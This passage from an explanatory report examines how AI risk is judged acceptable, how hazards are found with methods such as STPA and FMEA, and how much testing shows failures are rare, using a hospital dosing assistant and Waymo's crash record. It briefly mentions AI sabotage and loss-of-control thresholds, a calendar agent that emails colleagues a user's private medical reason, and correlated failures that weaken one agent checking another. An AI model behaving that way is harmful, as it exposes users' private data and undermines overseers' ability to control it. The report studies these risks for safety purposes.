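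This assumes that someone counted the children separately. Kroll and colleagues describe an American program that allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used past spending to measure how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they were worried about bias.

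### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act does not choose between these rules. It requires that the residual risk of high-risk systems, the risk left after protective measures, be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't say by whom. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing a standard, prEN 18228, to fill in the detail. They sent the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their national members for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the final version in March 2027. If the EU then lists the standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that it covers.

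The draft requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It adopts Guide 51's idea that acceptable risk reflects the current values of society, but the provider decides what those values mean for its product. In principle, two companies could sell the same X-ray program, set different limits on missed diagnoses, and both conform to the draft.

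One defence of this arrangement is that the standard has to cover recruitment programs as well as medical ones, and no single number could suit both. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also lets manufacturers set the acceptable levels of risk.

The draft does require providers to have criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk, since many small risks can add up to a large one. Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse and generally accepted good practice in the industry. Anyone under 18 belongs to a vulnerable group, so the maker of the invented program would find it hard to overlook the children. *AI Risk Management* also counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even when the person affected never notices it. It recognises some rights as absolute, meaning that nobody may limit them under any circumstances, so providers cannot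 justify harm to those rights by weighing it against benefits.

### Developers' capability thresholds

The companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models have written their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies for severe risks. All the policies concern dangers on the scale of biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so they wouldn't normally cover a chatbot's bad medical advice. A central part of these policies is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could pose severe risk and the developer has to add safeguards.

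OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. For a model at a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

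| Developer | Abilities covered | What crossing a threshold triggers | When the developer accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | A strong argument for safety, as a recommendation to the whole industry, and a less ambitious plan for Anthropic alone | When it believes the benefits justify it |
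| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research | Stronger security for the model and safeguards on its release | When it judges the risk "acceptable" |

Google DeepMind's framework has an exploratory level for models that can change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI's framework leaves out persuasion, which the company handles through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them.

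These thresholds describe what a model can do, not how much risk it poses. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", meaning without its safeguards. Estimating the risk would also require estimating how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would get past its safeguards, how many of those would succeed, and how many people each success would hurt. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one that anyone can download and alter. A capability threshold determines when safeguards are required, much as a building code requires sprinklers above a certain height.

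Some thresholds contain numbers, but the numbers measure capability, not the likelihood of harm. For example, Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

How useful a trigger is also depends on the response attached to it. After OpenAI introduced its two levels in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. By then OpenAI was already rewriting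 the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August.

Once the safeguards are in place, the developers decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Their frameworks describe the acceptable level with adjectives much like those in the ethics codes. Google DeepMind lists the factors it considers, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It also considers whether rival models are equally capable and less protected, in which case its own release adds little risk beyond what already exists, known as marginal risk.

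Anthropic has moved in the same direction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped trying to guarantee acceptable risk on its own, reasoning that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. OpenAI had loosened its own limit a year earlier. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had replaced a limit of "medium risk" with one that can shift when rivals release dangerous models.

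The reasoning is sound for a single release by one company. If every company follows it, though, each release can add only a little risk while the total keeps rising. Anthropic partly allows for this by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. It also requires approval from its board and an oversight trust when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

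### Who should set the threshold

Khlaaf and West mainly object that the companies are deciding how much risk is acceptable, when that decision belongs to the public. They take this principle from Starr, who held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Starr saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts also decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

Khlaaf and West argue that because no public body has set a tolerance for AI risk, developers have set their own and redefined safety to match, for instance by equating it with alignment or with a lack of certain abilities. In engineering, society sets the threshold first, and a safety case then shows that a system meets it. Khlaaf and West found that an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework reversed this order by using the safety case to set the target. They also criticise promises that a model will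 not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when the developer neither defines a catastrophe nor gives a probability. Companies can then call a system safe when no one has asked how many deaths would be too many. Khlaaf and West think talk of an arms race with China makes this easier to excuse.

The point about who decides still applies to current frameworks. At Anthropic, for instance, the chief executive and one other officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. It is harder to show that developers changed the terms to suit themselves, since CEN and CENELEC, which have no models to sell, also leave acceptable levels of risk to providers. The history is also less democratic than Khlaaf and West suggest. Their example of a nuclear threshold is a recommendation by Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial reactors.

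Developers reply that precise limits would be premature. Anthropic argues that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, because AI is changing too fast. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young. Aviation regulators had years of accident records to work from, but nobody has comparable records of pandemics that AI helped to cause. A number chosen now could be arbitrary or misleading. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply a series of small assumed probabilities, get a tiny result, and then ignore the danger.

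This reply is more convincing about measuring risk than about deciding how much to tolerate. Starr justified the nuclear limit by comparing it with the risks of everyday life, which he could do without a record of reactor accidents. Likewise, a parliament could set a limit on its citizens' yearly risk of death from AI before anyone knew how to check whether a model met it. The limit would settle few cases at first, but developers would know what they had to demonstrate and the public could tell when they had failed to do so.

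Some developers now accept that they should not decide alone. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. These would again be limits on capability, so someone would still have to decide at every step how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

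## How are the ways a system could cause harm found in advance?

Testers find only the problems they look for. Measuring how often an X-ray program misses a collapsed lung will not show a hospital that the night doctor's computer doesn't display the program's warnings. Assessment therefore starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers work out on paper how a system could cause harm, preferably before anyone builds it. A ready-made checklist, such as the European expert group's self-assessment list, covers only the dangers its writers foresaw.

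### Starting from failures

The two best-known methods were developed in military and space engineering, and both start from things that break. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every component of a machine, the ways each could fail and what would follow. They usually also score each failure by how severe, frequent and hard to notice it would be, and deal with the worst first. For a hospital pump that delivers a drug into a vein, one entry might be that the motor sticks, the patient gets no drug and an alarm sounds within a minute.

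To build a fault tree, engineers put an accident, such as an overdose, at the top and work down through its possible causes. They join causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where one is enough. Suppose a computer suggests too high a dose once in 1,000 times, and a nurse overlooks one in ten of these mistakes. If an overdose requires both errors, multiplying the two rates gives one overdose per 10,000 suggestions. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a nurse who has seen hundreds of good suggestions in a row may have stopped checking. If she overlooks nine mistakes in ten, overdoses are nine times as common as calculated.

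*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example of how wrong estimated failure rates can be. A manufacturer calculated that an airliner's lithium-ion battery cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut the power to it.

Fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) help little when harm occurs without a failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Parked cars on the state's ferries move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Slides published in 2018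 by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, list fault trees for failures that cause harm and FMEA for failures that may be harmless. For harm without any failure, they list only System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

### STPA on a hospital assistant

STPA rests on Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. It treats an accident as a failure of control by somebody or something that should have kept the system out of a dangerous state. An invented example can show the steps. A hospital assistant suggests doses of heparin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting. Too much heparin can make a patient bleed to death, and too little can let a clot block the lungs. The patient receives the drug through a pump, and about every six hours a laboratory measures how quickly the blood clots. The assistant reads the result and suggests a new pump rate, which a nurse accepts or changes.

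The analysts first ask what each person with a stake in the system values, and turn the answers into losses. Patients value their lives and their privacy, so the losses include death, injury and a leak of medical records. Next the analysts name the hazards, counting only states of the system that the hospital can do something about. An undiscovered stomach ulcer doesn't qualify, because it lies outside the hospital's control. "The model miscalculates" doesn't qualify either. It is one possible cause of a hazard, and starting from it would narrow the search too early. Two hazards that do qualify are:

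- H1: a patient receives more heparin than is safe in their present condition;
- H2: a patient receives too little heparin to prevent a dangerous clot.

Analysts turn a hazard into a safety constraint by stating what must not happen, for example that no patient may receive more heparin than is safe. They also add constraints for when prevention fails. For instance, if a patient does receive too much heparin, staff must find out in time to treat the bleeding.

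The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom, by what actions, and on what information. The table below shows this structure, with the highest authority at the top.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital drug committee | Sets dosing rules for staff and assistant | Incident reports |
| Doctor | Prescribes heparin and sets the target clotting time | Laboratory results, ward rounds |
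| Assistant | Suggests a pump rate to the nurse | Laboratory results, parts of the patient's record |
| Nurse | Sets the pump | The patient's condition, the pump's display |

Sometimes a flaw is visible from the drawing alone. In this hospital, the assistant receives no information about which rate the nurse chose. If she rejected its last suggestion, it will calculate the next one from a rate at which the pump never ran. Leveson and Thomas list it as a common mistake for a controller to assume that its earlier commands were carried out.

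In the third step of STPA, the analysts take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways: the controller doesn't give the action when it is necessary, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. The analysts must also record the circumstances for each entry, since a higher pump rate that is dangerous for some patients is vital for others. They keep an entry even if an alert nurse would probably catch the error, because STPA is a worst-case analysis.

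The fourth step is to trace the causes of each unsafe action. The controller may have broken down or followed a bad rule or instruction. It may also have relied on a wrong model of the situation, often because feedback was late, false or missing. The table shows the requirement that results from each of three unsafe actions by the assistant.

| Unsafe control action | One possible cause | Requirement |
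|---|---|---|
| Not given: the assistant suggests no reduction when the patient's blood is clotting too slowly (H1) | The laboratory filed the result under a temporary patient number, so it never reached the assistant | If no result arrives within seven hours of the last one, the assistant must alert the nurse and the doctor |
| Given wrongly: the assistant suggests a higher rate while the patient is bleeding (H1) | The nurse recorded the bleeding in free-text notes, which the assistant doesn't read | The assistant must not suggest a higher rate until the nurse has confirmed that she sees no bleeding |
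| Applied too long: the assistant still displays a rate after a newer test has made it wrong (H1, H2) | The ward's tablet lost its connection and kept the old screen | The tablet must remove a suggestion when a new result arrives or the connection drops |

All three could happen even if the model calculates every rate correctly from the data it receives, so testing its accuracy would reveal none of them. Analysts also look for correct actions that are carried out wrongly, as when the assistant suggests 12 millilitres an hour and the nurse types 21. A full analysis would also cover mistimed suggestions and repeat the process for the nurse, the doctor and the committee. Each requirement then gives testers something specific to check, for example by unplugging the network and watching the tablet.

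### What machine learning changes

Engineers can usually specify what each part of an aircraft should do. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. This makes it harder to explain unsafe actions, but interferes less with finding them. The hospital can list dangerous suggestions without knowing how the assistant arrives at them, but "the model learned something wrong" is always a possible cause, and it doesn't suggest a particular fix. *RL-STPA* (2026), a paper on control systems that learn by trial and error, notes that STPA's steps apply clearly to engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained ones.

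A model's performance also depends on data that other people collected, often for another purpose. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) therefore drew separate control diagrams for stages such as collecting data, building a model and using it. They studied a Dutch system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. A common cause of hazards was missing feedback between the people who assembled a dataset and those who later trained a model on it. For instance, the heparin assistant's developers might not know that the hospital that supplied their data used a different clotting test.

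Rismani and colleagues also found causes that conventional STPA rarely considers, because it assumes that a system's abilities stay fixed. Safeguards that suited an earlier version can become inadequate after retraining, an update or a change in who uses the system. The control structure can also change. Where a hospital required doctors to use the sepsis warnings, an officially advisory system in effect became a controller. The same would happen to the heparin assistant if nurses had to justify in writing every suggestion they rejected.

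Harms are hardest to find in advance when a system's use is open-ended. Rismani and colleagues found "use of an image generator" too vague to tell which hazards anyone could control, so they narrowed it to producing and publishing a particular storyboard. Khlaaf recommends borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in clear weather. The heparin assistant's domain could be adult patients on wards that test their blood every six hours, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such natural limits.

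### Studies of language models and agents

The companies that build the most capable models have been slow to adopt these methods. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way to identify hazards. Most published applications of these methods come from academic researchers.

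*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In its example, the user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues to explain why, revealing the treatment. The calendar and email tools both work as intended, and the harm comes from combining them. The analysis starts from what people value (the user's privacy, the colleagues' need for prompt notice) and derives two requirements: emails must leave out private reasons unless the user agrees, and every change must trigger a notice to everyone attending.

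Doshi and colleagues then turned these into rules about which data each tool may receive and the order in which the agent may call the tools. They want separate software to enforce the rules, because a second model that screens emails might not flag an appointment's title as sensitive. They had not yet built that software. The example also doesn't show that STPA can find unexpected problems, because they chose the leak as an illustration before they began. They considered only agents with a single task, arguing that nobody can state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

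*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most capable models. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must match a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they don't, another constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. This second constraint adds to the capability thresholds in developers' frameworks a requirement that someone notice, after release, if the model can do more than its evaluators thought.

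The clearest claim that STPA finds hazards that other methods miss comes from the sepsis study. Rismani and colleagues identified the hazard that a clinician misdiagnoses a baby after trusting or misreading an imperfect warning. They argue that an audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could produce acceptable results without revealing this hazard. This is very plausible, but they did not run such an audit for comparison.

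*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), from components to an agent's working loop, its behavior, and the network of agents and people around it. For "unsafe actions", the paper's table lists causes such as excessive permissions, warning signs such as an attempted destructive command, and controls such as an independent gate that the agent can't bypass. The paper also describes a failure that a list of parts would miss, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The table usefully collects known problems, but the three case studies concern self-driving cars, a classifier and errors in machine perception, so the table's value for agents is still untested.

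### Letting AI do the analysis

STPA involves a lot of repetitive listing, which suits language models. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built a free tool for this and report high accuracy on real analyses by engineers and researchers. Matching human analysts is a good start, but it doesn't show that a model would notice what they overlooked.

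Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, used ordinary software to create a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. A language model then had to fill in each entry or explain why it didn't apply, so it couldn't skip a category. They ran five models on an emergency braking system, a drug pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed the fewest unsafe control actions, averaging 45 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed the most, averaging 183. All five models were at least a year old by then, so newer ones may do better. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a fourfold difference means that a hospital relying on a single model could get a very incomplete analysis without knowing it.

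Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool. The hazards included citing safety standards that don't exist, sending out a report with unresolved errors, and letting a doctored system description distort the results. To prevent these, the team wrote 21 rules for the model and tried them on 20 requests designed to provoke such mistakes. The average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

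### Imagination, completeness and cost

Critics of hazard analysis point out that it depends on the analysts' imagination. If nobody at the hospital names loss of privacy as a loss, the later steps will not cover it. STPA's defenders reply that it at least structures that imagination. Rismani and colleagues argue that an explicit list of losses lets others see and challenge omissions, and they suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare results. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal pattern for describing causes, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps.

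Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that every dangerous suggestion by the heparin assistant must fall under one of them. Analysts still have to think of the specific cases, such as a patient who is already bleeding.

Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. In some cases the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified its cause. Such a blind test is good evidence, but it would be stronger if it came from people with less of a stake. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, and for details of some of the comparisons they point to workshops at MIT, their own university.

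The sources seem to disagree about the cost of STPA. Leveson and Thomas say that it takes much less time and money than traditional methods, while *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to help. Both can be right, because an aircraft maker that switches from FMEA may save money, whereas a software company that has never done a hazard analysis would be taking on a new expense. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents. That is a small expense for a large company, but a small developer may not have two engineers to spare.

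### Hazards that nobody has listed

Analysts can't prove that their list is complete, so they also need a way to deal with whatever is missing from it. Carmakers have a standard for this, ISO 21448 (2022), which covers driving systems that cause harm without malfunctioning, because their design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse them in foreseeable ways. Engineers who follow it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a weakness in the design becomes dangerous. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, for example, neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the white side of a lorry against a bright sky, according to Tesla's first statement, which Dobbe quotes.

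Under the standard, the development team sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the team already knows about them. If a situation is known to be hazardous, the team improves the design or restricts where the car may drive itself, and then tests the change. The team must also search for unknown hazards, for example with randomly varied simulations and long drives on public roads, and it handles any it finds in the same way. This work continues until the team has evidence that the remaining risk meets criteria it set beforehand. After customers start driving the cars, the team keeps monitoring for new hazards.

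A hospital could copy this by running the heparin assistant for some months with its suggestions hidden from the nurses, and investigating every large disagreement with what they did. That might reveal kinds of patient nobody had considered, but not whether nurses would trust the assistant too much, because they would never see its advice. With a general-purpose chatbot, even the search is hard to plan. Test drivers can choose roads like those customers will use. A chatbot's developer can study last month's conversations, but those won't show the new uses people find for each more capable model.

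## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

Once a hospital knows which suggestions from its heparin assistant would be dangerous, it can test how often the assistant makes them. If 1,000 test cases produce none, the true rate may still be above zero but too low to show up in 1,000 cases. The hospital can calculate how high that rate could be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

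(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A system that fails more often than that would pass such a test less than one time in 20. But if people use the system a million times a day, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day.

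A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6. The limit also rises if the test finds failures. At 95% confidence, it is about 0.47% with one failure in 1,000 trials and about 0.63% with two.

The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of non-stop flying by one aircraft. This is another reason aviation regulators don't judge software by a failure rate.

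### How far a driverless car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, the US traffic death rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's test cars drove themselves only about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

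Milder outcomes are more common, so they take less driving to measure. The minimum is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million miles for reported crashes.

These are minimums for a fleet with a perfect record. If the cars sometimes kill people, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, and even then the test would have a one in five chance of missing the difference. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes in the meantime. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

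*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little for Kalra and Paddock's totals, because each involves dozens of expected deaths. It doesn't affect their figure of 275 million miles, which they calculated without the normal distribution.

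A different criticism is that the calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car except its mileage. A researcher who had reanalysed the problem with colleagues argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already have. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than human drivers, and think there is a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it three times as deadly as they are. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the flaw falls to about 0.5%. If the engineers had first thought the two equally likely, it would still be about 4%. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but only if it is good, and the researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove.

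### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now has the kind of fleet that Kalra and Paddock thought unrealistic. It drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. By the end of June, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Most of these miles came after its service opened to the public, so they don't refute the point about proving safety before release.

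The company compares its crashes with police records from the same areas. Its human baseline includes all drivers of passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, except motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table gives crashes per million miles up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
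|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 79% to 85% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 85% to 99% |

The intervals come from analyzing Waymo's crash numbers with the exact Poisson method, a standard way to handle counts of rare events, and treating the human rates as exact. The interval for serious crashes is wide because Waymo's cars had only three, where human drivers would have had about 58.

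These intervals account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. For example, American drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Researchers can also make a mistake by dividing the number of crashes, rather than the number of crashed vehicles, by the miles all vehicles drive. Because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, this makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

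Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed articles by its own researchers, the latest of which (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that American insurers fund, described an outside check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes that companies had reported between 2021 and 2024 and kept the 22% that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

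In San Francisco, however, the overall reduction was only 35%, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and the gap between them shows how much the result can depend on what researchers count. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than human drivers'.

The average also combines very different results for different types of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. These totals include crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, a 2025 review of 45 major crashes, attributes most of them to human error. The clearest exception was a mechanical failure in which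 a wheel came off.

Sceptics raise several other objections:

- **New cars are safer than old ones.** The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.
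- **An empty taxi has no passenger to injure.** Waymo accepts that this explains part of the reduction in injuries. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and those crashes fell by the same 82%.
- **The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers.** Britain's standard of careful and competent drivers calls for a stricter comparison. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate in the same way.
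- **The roads are relatively easy.** Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cities in the comparison also get little snow.

Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file reports with the mix among human drivers. This can show that a relatively small share of a company's crashes happen at junctions, but not whether the company has few crashes overall.

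Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful result. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that minimum applies only if the fleet has had no deaths and is compared with the average death rate on all American roads.

The rule of three also helps interpret results from single cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Atlanta and Los Angeles because it had none in either city. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is worse than the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles it drove 67 million miles, so the upper limit is about 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

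### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that every trial is independent and that the system and its surroundings stay the same. AI systems often break both assumptions.

Suppose a hospital tests its heparin assistant on 100 patient records, runs each one ten times, and finds no dangerous suggestion in 1,000 trials. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same record, the repeats add no information, so the hospital effectively has 100 trials and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.3%. The same problem arises when a tester writes 1,000 variations on a few themes.

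Failures in use tend to come in clusters because every copy of a program has the same flaws. Pan and colleagues studied 224 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when Waymo's test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. If these events were independent, the data would be weak evidence of an improvement of about 2% a month. But the monthly numbers varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer tell the improvement from chance. They also cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A company that uses one agent to check another therefore can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

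Conditions also change. A clean record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safely a car will drive on snow, and a chatbot's record with last year's users may not apply to this year's. Separately, test cases may never have resembled real use, a problem that affects benchmarks in particular.

Updates cause the most trouble, because developers release them constantly and a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. They would treat an AI system's changes to itself the same way, as a series of repairs that each need new evidence.

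Waymo's figures combine all the versions of its software and hardware since driverless service began. If Waymo replaced its software every month and counted only the current version, it would have about 17 million miles of data. Human drivers would have three or four serious crashes in that distance. Even if the new version had none, the upper limit on its serious crash rate would be 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21, and a single crash would make the comparison inconclusive. The comparison would still be clear for injury crashes, because human drivers would have about 64.

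Waymo defends combining data from different versions of its system by noting that researchers do the same for technologies such as automatic braking, where they even combine data from different manufacturers. The combined data is a reasonable basis for judging how the service has affected road safety so far. It can't show that next month's version is safe, and Waymo doesn't use it for that, but reviews each new version separately before release. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to go driverless in four more cities and had begun testing its system on a different car, so its past record will be less representative of its future fleet.

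How much an update weakens earlier evidence depends on what it changes. A new voice for passenger announcements should not make the earlier crash record less relevant. Retraining the model that recognises pedestrians could change its behaviour in any situation, and engineers have to test it widely because they can't determine the effects by inspecting the model.

### Agents that succeed once and fail on a repeat

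A language-model agent may give different results on the same task even if the agent itself hasn't changed. It might cancel the right airline booking on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday after an identical request. Most benchmarks run each task once and report the share of successes, so they don't measure this variation.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical industries and proposes twelve measures for them. The Princeton team released the first version in February 2026 and later corrected and extended it.

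| Dimension | What the team measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use a similar mix of actions, take them in a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a combined score for both |
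| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules of its task, and how severe its violations are |

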